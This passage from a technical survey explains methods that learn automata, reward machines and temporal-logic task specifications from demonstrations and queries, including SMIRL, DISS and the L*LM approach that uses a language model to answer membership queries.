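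where $i$ runs over demonstrations, $j$ runs over steps, and $C$ collects the transition probabilities, which don't depend on $\theta$. Since $\log \pi_\theta(a|z)$ equals $Q_\theta(z,a) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(z,a')}$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{i,j} \Big[ \frac{\partial Q_\theta(z_{ij},a_{ij})}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a'|z_{ij})\, \frac{\partial Q_\theta(z_{ij},a')}{\partial \theta} \Big].$$

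Let $D(z,a)$ stand for the derivative of $Q_\theta(z,a)$ with respect to $\theta$. These derivatives satisfy an equation of their own, in which $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next product state $z'$ and the current policy's move $a'$ from there:

$$D(z,a) = \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[D(z',a')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. Its solution is the discounted sum of how much a change in $\theta$ would alter each reward on the rest of the flight. The bracket in the gradient compares that sum after the demonstrator's move with its average over the moves the current policy might make. Each update therefore raises the rewards that tend to follow the demonstrator's choices relative to those that tend to follow the policy's choices.

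Suppose the vehicle has just visited region 0 and the current policy picks each of the four directions equally often, while the demonstrator always heads for the trees. The update then raises the reward for trees at node $q_1$. It may also change the rewards at other nodes, because the nodes share most of the network's weights, but demonstrations from those nodes will counteract the change if it is wrong.

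### Success rates

Memarian and colleagues trained each method on one map and tested it on ten randomly generated ones. They compared their method with memoryless IRL and with IRL that had four visited bits, one for each region type. The average success rates on the test maps were:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, then reward on the product | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Four visited bits | 0.93 | 0.11 |
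| Memoryless | 0.002 | 0.003 |

On task 2, the bits reached 0.89 and memoryless IRL reached 0.02. The automaton method's figures come from its last iteration, when it already had a correct automaton, so they measure how well the reward learning works with the right memory. The small number of iterations is separate evidence that $L^*$ finds that memory.

The bits nearly match the automaton on task 1 and collapse on task 3. Memarian and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to region 0 appearing twice in the sequence. This is easy to check by writing out the bits at each stage:

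| Visited so far | Node | Bits for regions 0, 1, 2, 3 | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $q_0$ | 0000 | 0 |
| 0 | $q_1$ | 1000 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | $q_2$ | 1100 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | $q_3$ | 1110 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | $q_4$ | 1111 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | $q_5$ | 1111 | finished |

The bits have a different value at each of the five points where the vehicle has to choose a destination. Only the last leg and the finish share the same bits. If a flight ends when the vehicle completes the task, the policy loses no information it needs because of the repeated region. In the three-cell task, by contrast, the bits were the same at two decisions that required opposite moves.

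Memarian and colleagues do not say whether a flight ends there. If it continues, their explanation could be right. A vehicle whose bits are 1111 would still be attracted to region 0 after finishing, and since it must move at every step, it might leave the centre and come back. Under their definition of the failure node, that extra visit would turn a success into a failure.

Another weakness of the bits, that they don't register some mistakes, could also explain the result. Task 3 has five decisions, and three of the four region types are forbidden at each, so there are 15 ways to go wrong. Nine of these are visits to a region type whose bit is already on, which leave the bits unchanged. For example, a vehicle on its way from region 1 to region 2 might cross region 0 again. The automaton then moves to the failure node, but the bits stay at 1100, the same as for an attempt that is still on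 course.

This makes the reward harder to learn. With the automaton, the network can discourage every mistake by assigning a low reward to the failure node, whereas with the bits it has to learn a separate penalty for each forbidden region at each stage. A reward that does this exists, but one training map may not be enough for the network to find it.

Two further tasks would separate the explanations. A strict order of 0, 1, 2, 3 repeats no region but still allows many invisible mistakes, so a collapse there would suggest that the mistakes are the cause. In the order 0, 1, 0, 2, repetition would make the bits insufficient, because they are 1100 both when the vehicle should return to region 0 and when it should go on to region 2.

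### Whether the answers are rewards in disguise

Topper and colleagues objected to this method because a teacher's answers are a form of reward information, and the details of the algorithm strengthen their objection. The answer to a membership query is what the environment reports at the end of the flight, so the demonstrator doesn't need to know the rule. The algorithm also uses this report on its own simulated flights to measure the success rate and find counterexamples. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a reward of 1 for success would receive much the same signal. The automaton stage therefore resembles the method of Rens and colleagues, who ran $L^*$ on rewards that the agent collected itself.

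It is also unclear how much the IRL stage contributes. With a correct automaton and a labelling function, a designer could assign a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting node and compute a policy for any map without demonstrations. The learned reward might be easier to plan with, or it might capture the demonstrator's flying preferences, such as keeping away from rocks. But Memarian and colleagues score only whether the vehicle completes the task, and their baselines do not include the simple reward.

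The method has particular difficulty learning preferences between different ways of completing a task. Suppose bringing either tea or coffee to the office completes the task, but the expert prefers to bring coffee. Both traces get a "yes", so $L^*$ puts carrying tea and carrying coffee on the same node, and the network can't reward the two deliveries differently. The demonstrations don't reveal the preference either, because the demonstrator flies whichever sequence the algorithm requests.

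The answers provide information that successful demonstrations lack. A thousand perfect flights through regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 fit both the strict automaton and the one that lets the vehicle start again after a mistake, but one failed flight on request is enough to tell them apart. The method is useful where somebody can try out sequences and see whether they work, but this is an easier problem than learning from behaviour alone.

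### Learning the automaton from demonstrations alone

Saqur and colleagues use the same two stages without the questions. Their method, SMIRL, takes expert trajectories and a labelling function, and searches for an automaton that makes the expert's next label easy to predict. The search adapts one that Toro Icarte's group developed for agents that explore by themselves.

For each node $u$ and label $l$, let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of labels that ever come next in the demonstrations. The search minimises

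$$\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \sum_t \log |N_{u_t,l_t}|$$

over automata with at most a fixed number of nodes, where $u_t$ and $l_t$ are the node and label at step $t$. A step costs nothing if only one label ever follows that combination, and it costs more when several do.

In the coffee corridor, the expert's labels are –, c, –, o, including the starting cell. With a single node, the hallway label "–" is followed once by c and once by o, so each of the two hallway steps adds $\log 2$ to the objective, about 1.39 in total. An automaton that changes node on reading c separates the two hallway steps and reduces the total to zero, so the search finds the memory for "holding coffee" without needing a reward or anyone to answer questions.

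SMIRL then runs maximum entropy IRL on the product. Its reward is a weighted sum of the labels, with separate weights at each node. This makes the reward simpler than the vehicle's reward network and close to a reward machine as defined earlier.

The weakness of this objective is that it rewards predicting the expert's whole route, including parts that don't belong to the task. Saqur and colleagues show the automaton that SMIRL learned for delivering both coffee and mail in an office grid. It has six nodes, although four are enough. One of its transitions exists only because the expert's path to the coffee passed through D, a marked location irrelevant to the delivery. If the expert had started elsewhere, SMIRL would have learned a different automaton for the same task.

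The extra nodes did not stop SMIRL from learning all four ordered tasks in that office: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations in order. The two baselines, apprenticeship learning and ordinary maximum entropy IRL, failed on these tasks. On the simple task of reaching one location, SMIRL needed fewer rounds of reward learning than either baseline. Neither baseline had any memory, so these results show that the learned automaton is better than no memory, but not that it is better than visited bits or a sliding window.

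Saqur and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints, which had to touch coloured balls according to a rule. Each method learned from 16 expert trajectories, and the baselines were again memoryless. The rules were:

- touch the red or the green ball, then the blue one;
- touch the blue ball unless a random "cancel" event occurs, in which case touch the red one;
- touch all four balls in a fixed order;
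- touch the red or the green ball, then the blue one unless "cancel" occurs, then the yellow one.

SMIRL learned the first three rules. The baselines levelled off at the partial reward for reaching the final ball because they never learned the earlier conditions. On the last rule, whose correct automaton has seven nodes, SMIRL did worse than the baselines. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search had settled on a wrong automaton, and they note that further training would not have helped because the reward stage cannot correct the automaton.

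## Inferring yes-or-no task specifications from unlabelled demonstrations

SMIRL works without a teacher, but it also learned details of the expert's route that were irrelevant to the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, also use recordings alone. They score a task specification by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. The demonstrations are unlabelled, so the learner isn't told which attempts succeeded.

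The robot in this example moves on a grid with four kinds of coloured tile: lava, water, drying and recharging. It has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it also has to visit a drying tile before it recharges. The robot already knows the first rule, and the demonstrations are supposed to teach it the second. The second rule requires memory because the robot may be wet or dry when it arrives at a recharging tile.

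Yes-or-no specifications make it easy to add a rule, because the combined task accepts the traces that both rules accept. If a designer adds two reward functions together, the resulting behaviour depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor. Even a single learned reward can fail when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward for the first rule alone, and the best path under that reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they removed one charging tile from the grid, the best path under the same reward went through lava.

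A yes-or-no rule can't directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible, but it can sometimes produce the same behaviour. For example, if a runner risks losing at every step, the rule "win the race" gives them a reason to hurry.

### Success compared with chance

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the $n$ demonstrations satisfy a candidate specification, and that an agent acting at random would satisfy it with probability $r$. The candidate's log score is

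$$n\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\,\right] \quad \text{if } p \ge r,$$

and the method rules the candidate out if $p < r$. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, the score is approximately the log of the candidate's posterior probability, up to a constant that is the same for all of them.

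The coffee corridor shows how this works. With three moves per episode, there are eight equally likely sequences of random moves. Given a single demonstration of left, right, right, the scores are:

| Candidate | Random sequences that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| anything at all | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| reach the office | 5 of 8 | 0.47 |
| visit counter and office, in either order | 2 of 8 | 1.39 |
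| visit the counter, then the office | 1 of 8 | 2.08 |

The demonstration satisfies all four candidates, but it is the least likely to satisfy the last one by accident.

A rule can also score well when some demonstrations break it. If nine out of ten demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy 10 per cent of the time, the rule scores about 17.6. A rule that all ten satisfy, but that random actions satisfy 80 per cent of the time, scores only about 2.2. The first rule is therefore more than four million times as probable as the second.

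The condition $p \ge r$ is needed because the divergence is the same for a rule and its opposite. Without it, a rule that only one demonstration in ten satisfies, but random actions satisfy 90 per cent of the time, would also score 17.6.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the trajectory distributions with success rate $p$, the method uses the one closest to random behaviour. In this distribution, each successful trajectory has $p/r$ times its probability under random behaviour, and each failed one has $(1-p)/(1-r)$ times. The score is the logarithm of the product of these factors over the demonstrations.

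If two rules accept the same demonstrations, the stricter one scores at least as well. Suppose the expert happens to pass location D on the way to the coffee in all ten demonstrations, and requiring D halves the random success rate. The rule "D, then coffee, then office" would score $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ more than the correct rule and be about a thousand times as probable. The method would make the same mistake as SMIRL unless the list of candidates excluded this rule.

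### Searching 930 candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues generated 930 candidate specifications from a small grammar of temporal logic formulas over the four colours. Each candidate combines the rule the robot already knows with a possible second rule. Some of these second rules are odd, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before it enters lava. The learner had five demonstrations.

Counting the demonstrations that satisfy a candidate is quick. Computing the random success rate $r$ takes longer, about 0.4 seconds per candidate on average, and no efficient general algorithm is known. The search is therefore designed to compute $r$ for as few candidates as possible.

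To do this, it arranges the candidates in a lattice, with stricter rules below the looser rules that they imply. The lattice runs from a rule that nothing satisfies at the bottom to a rule that everything satisfies at the top. Moving up the lattice never lowers the random success rate $r$, so a looser rule can't score higher than a stricter rule below it unless it accepts more demonstrations. The search works upwards from the bottom and computes $r$ only when a candidate accepts more demonstrations than every candidate directly below it.

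This search found exactly the intended rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet. It took about 95 seconds and computed 172 of the 930 random success rates, or about 18 per cent. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report a roughly 5.5-fold improvement over brute force, which is close to the ratio of those two counts. The 95 seconds don't seem to include building the lattice, which required a logic solver to work out which candidates imply which others. The researchers point out that this work can run in parallel and that the lattice can be reused in any grid with the same colours.

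### Separating skill from luck

The score is flawed when moves have random outcomes, because it makes every successful trajectory more likely by the same factor, whether the success came from a good decision or from luck. Gleave and Toyer warned against this older shortcut in maximum entropy IRL.

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a bridge or by a longer path. The bridge drops it into lava half the time, and the path is always safe. A robot that chooses at random succeeds 75 per cent of the time. For an expert with a 99 per cent success rate, the model scales up both kinds of success equally:

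| Outcome | Random robot | Expert according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| safe path | 50% | 66% |
| bridge, lucky | 25% | 33% |
| bridge, falls | 25% | 1% |

According to the model, the expert uses the bridge 34 per cent of the time but almost never falls, even though the bridge fails half the time. This would be possible only if the expert knew in advance when the bridge would hold. An expert with a 99 per cent success rate can use the bridge at most 2 per cent of the time.

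Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, fix this with causal entropy, which measures how random each action is given only what has happened so far, so the predicted policy cannot depend on future luck. It leads to the usual soft Bellman equations, with $\sigma = 1$, no discounting and the whole history in place of the state. The only reward is $\theta$, given at the end of the episode if the history satisfies the specification. The equations take an ordinary average over chance outcomes and use the soft maximum only for the agent's choices. A binary search finds the $\theta$ for which the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrations do. In the bridge example, $Q$ is $\theta/2$ for the bridge and $\theta$ for the path, and $\theta \approx 7.8$ gives the correct 2 per cent.

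The difference matters most when a demonstration fails. In one of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's examples, the only demonstration is an attempt to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, and it fails because of a downward wind. With the causal model, the intended task was more than three times as likely as avoiding red alone, reaching yellow alone or having no task.

The earlier model ranked the intended task last, with a log-likelihood of −3.17, barely below the −3.16 for reaching yellow alone. This happened because a failed demonstration multiplies a task's likelihood by $(1-p)/(1-r)$, which is smallest for the task that is hardest to complete by chance. The earlier model uses only the fact that the attempt failed, whereas the causal model also uses what the agent was trying to do at each step.

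### Compressing the tree of histories

Solving these equations directly requires a tree of all possible histories, which branches at every action and every chance outcome. With $|A|$ actions, $|A_e|$ chance outcomes and $\tau$ steps, the tree has $(|A|\cdot|A_e|)^\tau$ leaves. If an agent has four moves and each can slip or not, the tree has about 1.1 billion leaves after ten steps and 35 trillion after fifteen.

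Most of this tree is repeated, because many histories lead to the same state and automaton node at the same time step. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore use a decision diagram, which merges identical subtrees and removes any branching point whose branches all lead to the same result. For example, once the robot has touched lava, its later moves can't change the outcome, so the diagram leaves them out.

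The algorithm adds $\ln|A|$ to the value for every decision it skips, because a soft choice between $|A|$ actions that are each worth $\alpha$ is worth $\alpha + \ln|A|$. Skipped chance events add nothing, because the average of equal values is the same value.

To avoid building the full tree first, the algorithm encodes actions and chance events as bits, so that a slip with probability 1/32 corresponds to five fair coins all landing heads. It builds the diagram from smaller diagrams for the environment and the specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length. They note that, with a known automaton, the same calculation could be done on the product with a step counter added, but they expect the diagram to be much smaller in practice.

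They tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid with ten-step episodes and a 1/32 chance of slipping left on each move. There were six demonstrations, including one in which the robot kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The last column gives the log-likelihood of the demonstrations relative to random behaviour:

| Specification | Nodes in diagram | Build time | Relative log-likelihood |
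|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all | 1 | 0.48 s | 0 |
| avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
| recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 2 s | 15 |
| all three rules | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The full task is the most likely specification despite the failed demonstration, at about 160,000 ($e^{12}$) times as likely as the next one, which leaves out the lava rule. The diagrams are also small, whereas an explicit product with a step counter would need 2,560 entries for every node of the automaton.

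Unlike the earlier score, this one can be negative. The specification "avoid lava" scores −22 by itself, even though at least five of the six demonstrations avoided lava. This is probably because an expert who cared only about lava would have stayed further away from it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only these eight specifications. They left open how to find promising candidates and how to choose a prior that prevents overfitting. The prior still matters because causal entropy doesn't solve the problem with location D. The causal model and the earlier model are the same when moves are deterministic, so an unnecessary requirement gains just as much under both.

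### The scaling objection

Topper and colleagues considered comparing their Bayesian method with the lattice search but decided that the lattice search would be too slow. It has to check, for every pair of candidates, whether either implies the other. This is feasible for 930 candidates, but they wanted to search all reward machines of a given size. Even small problems had millions of candidates and trillions of pairs, which they estimated would take weeks or months to check.

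The numbers are similar for plain DFAs. A DFA with three nodes and four colours has 12 transitions, each with three possible targets, and eight possible sets of accepting nodes. This gives $3^{12} \times 8$, or about 4.25 million, automata and 9 trillion pairs, if automata that differ only in node numbering count separately. Scoring every automaton without a lattice would avoid the pairs but would still take about 20 days at 0.4 seconds each.

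The objection applies to the lattice search but not to scoring specifications against demonstrations. More than two years earlier, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a method that needs no lattice. Topper and colleagues' other criticism, that this approach learns only yes-or-no tasks and not graded rewards, also applies to DISS.

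### Turning surprise into labelled examples

Programs that find a small DFA consistent with a set of accepted and rejected traces already exist. DISS uses one of these programs to learn from demonstrations, and makes up the labelled traces itself. It repeats three steps:

1. The DFA learner proposes a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start, there are none.
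2. A planner computes the causal entropy policy for this automaton. DISS uses the policy to find decisions in the demonstrations that would be surprising if the automaton were correct.
3. DISS samples a path that departs from the demonstration at such a decision, reverses the label that the automaton gives it, and adds it to the examples.

Suppose the current automaton for the recharging grid represents "avoid lava and reach a charger". In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water and then goes to a drying tile, although there is a more direct route to the charger. This detour is surprising under the current automaton, so DISS labels the direct route from water to charger as a failure. The next automaton has to reject that route, so it needs a state that records that the robot is wet.

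DISS finds the surprising decisions with a gradient. Consider a demonstration with only one decision. Let $Q$ be the value of the action that the demonstrator took and $W$ the combined soft value of all the alternatives. The surprise is the negative log-probability of the action, and its derivative with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{Q}}{e^{Q}+e^{W}}\right] = \frac{e^{W}}{e^{Q}+e^{W}} = 1-\pi(a),$$

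where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the demonstrator's action. If the policy gives the action a probability of 0.95, making the alternatives less valuable changes little. If it gives the action a probability of 0.1, the derivative is 0.9, so relabelling a successful alternative as a failure should help considerably.

The gradient can have the opposite sign for chance events. If the demonstrator took an action that risked an outcome the current automaton rejects, relabelling that outcome as acceptable makes the choice less surprising.

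The labels are only guesses, so DISS needs a way to recover from bad ones. It uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. Every ten iterations, it also returns to one of the better sets of examples it has already found. It scores automata by their energy, which is the length of the automaton's description plus the surprise of the demonstrations, and lower energy is better.

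The length penalty helps prevent the learner from wrongly requiring location D. With two demonstrations, requiring D would reduce the surprise by only $2\ln 2 \approx 1.4$, which is probably too little to justify a larger automaton. With a hundred, the reduction would be about 69 but the penalty would stay the same, so more data of the same kind could bring the mistake back.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests of DISS on the recharging grid. In the harder test, the learner had two complete demonstrations and no knowledge of the task. In the easier one, it had a single unfinished demonstration but already knew the first rule. They compared DISS with a search that tries the smallest automata first and with a version of DISS that picks decisions at random.

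DISS found automata with lower energy in far fewer iterations than either alternative. In the easier test, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the harder test, the energy dropped sharply at iteration 15, when DISS inferred that touching lava makes success impossible. In both tests, it learned that a wet robot has to dry off before recharging.

The differences in running time were less consistent:

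| Method | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| random decisions | 764 s | 464 s |
| smallest automata first | 617 s | 820 s |

Most of this time went on computing a policy for each new automaton. DISS often proposed the same automaton more than once, so it had fewer policies to compute, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues thought comparing running times would favour it unfairly. The experimenters also removed blank tiles from the traces and collapsed repeated colours into one. This helped all three methods and favours automata that don't count.

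The learned automata still differed from the correct one. Some of the differences concerned what happens after the agent reaches a tile that effectively ends the episode, given this grid and the 15-step limit. The demonstrations couldn't show which automaton was correct in these cases because the different automata lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, demonstrations in a grid without lava can't show that a robot should avoid it.

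If two actions have the same effect, DISS may treat one as an alternative to the other and so label the demonstrator's own successful path as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate automaton gives them different values.

A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022), repeated the DISS experiment with several small automata instead of one large one. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) again asked a person about the recharging task. The person could either label a trace as good or bad, or say which of two traces was better.

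### A language model as the teacher

In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to answer membership queries, which ask whether a particular trace completes the task. The user describes the task to the model in ordinary language. In Memarian and colleagues' work, the demonstrator had to answer the same kind of query by flying.

The questions are part of the first step of DISS. The DFA learner finds the two smallest automata that fit all the labels so far, picks a trace that only one of them accepts and asks the language model about it. A "yes" or "no" answer rules out at least one of the two. A grammar restricts the model's output to free reasoning followed by "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the learner adds no label and asks about another trace.

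Asking the model to write out the whole automaton worked much worse. In early trials, the automata had a seemingly random structure. The experiments used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, so newer models might do better.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on the recharging grid with two demonstrations and up to 32 questions per iteration. Without questions, which is plain DISS, no run reached the energy of the correct automaton before the iteration limit. More questions generally led to lower energy. Many runs found exactly the correct automaton, and others found one that was nearly indistinguishable from it in that grid.

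Even when the description contained all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 iterations of DISS to find a good automaton. The first iteration relies entirely on the language model's answers because DISS has not yet analysed the demonstrations, so the later improvement must have come at least partly from the demonstrations.

A harder test omitted the drying rule from the description. Leaving it out made little difference, apparently because the demonstrations supplied the missing information. This result is more interesting, since someone who can state every rule could write the automaton directly.

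Allowing the model to answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without this option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. The resulting automata had features that neither the description nor the examples supported.

Although the method is named after $L^*$, the $L^*$ learner never did better than the elimination learner and often did worse. It queries many traces that turn out not to matter, and each query risks a wrong answer. It also cannot handle "unsure" answers, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues counted them as "no". Leaving out the drying rule hurt $L^*$ much more.

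In one published exchange, from a run without the "unsure" option, the model answers seven questions and checks only one rule each time. That is enough to justify its three "no" answers, because a trace fails if it breaks any rule. Its four "yes" answers could be wrong, though, because those traces may have broken a rule the model didn't check.

The method guarantees that the final automaton agrees with the labelled examples, but not that the labels are correct. It also stores and reuses the model's answers, so the model has no chance to correct a mistake. The demonstrations can still expose a wrong automaton if the expert's behaviour looks surprising under it, but only if the mistake affects behaviour in the demonstration environment.

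A revised version, *L\*LM* (2025), appeared at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems. *LATMOS* (2025), which cites this work, addresses the related problem of learning an automaton model of a task from sequences of observations.

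## Inferring a temporal logic formula instead of an automaton

The 930 candidates in the lattice search were temporal logic formulas, written in a small grammar designed for the recharging grid. *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2021) searches a much larger set of formulas for one that explains an expert's traces. These formulas translate into automata, so a learned formula can be used with the same product.

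### Next, eventually, always and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is either true or false of a trace, starting from the first label. These examples use the coffee corridor, where c is the counter and o is the office:

| Operator | Example | Meaning | c, –, o | o, –, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next, $\mathbf{X}$ | $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,o$ | the third label is the office | true | false |
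| eventually, $\mathbf{F}$ | $\mathbf{F}\,o$ | the robot reaches the office | true | true |
| always, $\mathbf{G}$ | $\mathbf{G}(c \to \mathbf{F}\,o)$ | every visit to the counter leads to the office | true | false |
| until, $\mathbf{U}$ | $\neg o\ \mathbf{U}\ c$ | the robot stays out of the office until it has coffee | true | false |

The basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds at a step if $\psi$ holds then or later and $\varphi$ holds at every step from then until $\psi$ does. "Eventually $\varphi$" is short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never holds. Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but demonstrations end, so many learners use a finite-trace version, LTL$_f$, in which any "next" formula is false at the last label.

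The coffee task is $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}\,o)$, or "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office". This formula also accepts o, –, c, –, o, where the robot makes a pointless first trip to the office. Requiring $\neg o\ \mathbf{U}\ c$ as well would rule out that first trip.

### From a formula to a reward machine

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, translate formulas into reward machines in two steps, with a DFA in between. For the coffee formula, the first step is easy to do by hand, because each node of the DFA can stand for what the robot still has to do:

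- At $u_0$, the robot still has to satisfy $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}\,o)$. Reading o or "–" changes nothing, and reading c leads to $u_1$.
- At $u_1$, only $\mathbf{F}\,o$ remains. Reading c or "–" changes nothing, and reading o leads to $u_2$.
- At $u_2$, nothing remains. This is the only accepting node, and the DFA never leaves it.

The second step assigns a reward of 1 to the move into $u_2$ and 0 to every other move. This gives the same three-node reward machine defined earlier for the coffee task, so the product and everything that runs on it do not change.

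Some formulas need more care when they are converted to rewards. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes the usual conversion as a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. For the rule "never enter the mail room", the starting node is already accepting, so the robot would receive a reward at every step until it broke the rule. To reward the robot only once for obeying the rule, a designer has to give the reward at the end of the episode.

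The automaton can also be much larger than the formula. In the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although Camacho and colleagues report that the available tools work well in practice. One of their examples is a task in a Minecraft-like game, where the agent has to collect wood and iron in any order and then use a factory:

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{factory}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{factory}).$$

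The smallest DFA for this has five nodes: nothing collected, wood only, iron only, both, and finished. With ten materials, the formula would have ten such clauses, but the DFA would need 1,025 nodes, one for each subset of the materials plus the finished node.

### Scoring formulas on traces

In Afzal and colleagues' introductory example, an agent on a four-by-four grid has to pick up cargo. From then on it must avoid dangerous cells and reach a rendezvous point:

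$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{cargo} \wedge \mathbf{G}\big(\text{cargo} \to (\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{danger} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{rendezvous})\big).$$

The trace (danger, cargo, rendezvous) satisfies this formula because the danger comes before the pickup, while (danger, cargo, danger, rendezvous) violates it. The learner receives traces of both kinds, labelled positive and negative, and searches for the highest-scoring formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one.

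To reduce overfitting, Afzal and colleagues allow only "eventually" and "always" as temporal operators. Their learner can therefore find $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}\,o)$ but not the stricter $\neg o\ \mathbf{U}\ c$.

The score $V(\varphi, w)$ measures how well a formula $\varphi$ fits a trace $w$. A plain label, or a negated one, scores 1 if it is true of the first position and 0 otherwise. The other scores are built from these:

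$$V(\varphi \wedge \psi, w) = \beta\, V(\varphi,w)\,V(\psi,w), \qquad V(\varphi \vee \psi, w) = \beta\,\frac{V(\varphi,w)+V(\psi,w)}{2},$$

$$V(\mathbf{F}\varphi, w) = \beta\,\alpha^{t}\,V(\varphi, w_t), \qquad V(\mathbf{G}\varphi, w) = \beta \sum_i \alpha^i\, V(\varphi, w_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the trace without its first $i$ labels, and $t$ is the first position at which $\varphi$ holds. An "always" formula scores 0 if $\varphi$ fails anywhere, and an "eventually" formula scores 0 if $\varphi$ never holds. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.8 to penalise nesting, and $\alpha$ was $1/e \approx 0.37$ to give later events less weight.

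Suppose that the building also has a mail room, m, which the coffee task doesn't involve. On the single good trace c, –, o, some candidate formulas score as follows:

| Candidate | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg m$ | never enter the mail room | 1.20 |
| $c$ | the first label is the counter | 1 |
| $\mathbf{F}\,c$ | eventually get coffee | 0.80 |
| $\mathbf{F}\,o$ | eventually reach the office | 0.11 |
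| $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}\,o)$ | get coffee, then reach the office | 0.07 |

The correct formula ranks last, and the top-ranked formula is a rule about a room that the expert had no reason to visit. The learner can't identify the task from the score without negative traces. The failed trace o, –, c eliminates every wrong candidate in the table except $c$, and c, –, c eliminates that one. Other wrong formulas are consistent with both failures, such as $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,o$, which on a finite trace means that the last label is the office. It scores 0.26, so the learner would need a third failure, such as o, –, o, to reject it.

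The score can also favour a longer formula over a simpler one. Putting a second "always" in front of $\mathbf{G}\,\neg m$ doesn't change its meaning, but it raises the score from 1.20 to 1.37 under the published definition. A depth limit is therefore needed to keep the formula short.

### Searching for the best formula

Afzal and colleagues propose two main ways to search for a formula. The first gives a constraint solver an empty syntax tree of fixed depth. The solver fills each position with an operator or label, using constraints that calculate the formula's score on every trace, and maximises the lowest score among the positive traces.

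The second method, compositional ranking, starts with single labels and repeatedly combines them with the allowed operators. It discards formulas that are never true in the traces, then sorts the rest by score. It can miss the best formula but is about a thousand times faster.

The main test used random 10-by-10 grids and common types of rule, such as "$p$ never happens" and "every $p$ eventually leads to $q$". Each rule had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative traces of 100 to 150 steps. Afzal and colleagues turned each learned formula into an automaton and computed an optimal policy on the product. They compared this policy's value under the true reward with that of the truly optimal policy. The baseline was Neider and Gavran's tool from *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), which finds a smallest formula consistent with the labelled traces.

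| Method | Mean error | Input size |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solver | 0.031 | 1,000 |
| Compositional ranking | 0.037 | 200,000 |
| Neider and Gavran's tool | 0.112 | 1,000 |

The constraint solver and the baseline timed out on the full data, so they ran on random subsets. Afzal and colleagues' two methods both recovered every rule exactly except "every $p$ eventually leads to $q$", for which they found close alternatives with errors of 0.25 to 0.35. The paper lists eight rules, and an error of that size on one of them would account for nearly all of the mean error.

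The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret. Neider and Gavran's tool doesn't rank formulas of the same size, so Afzal and colleagues averaged the errors of five formulas it returned. In several cases the correct formula was one of the five.

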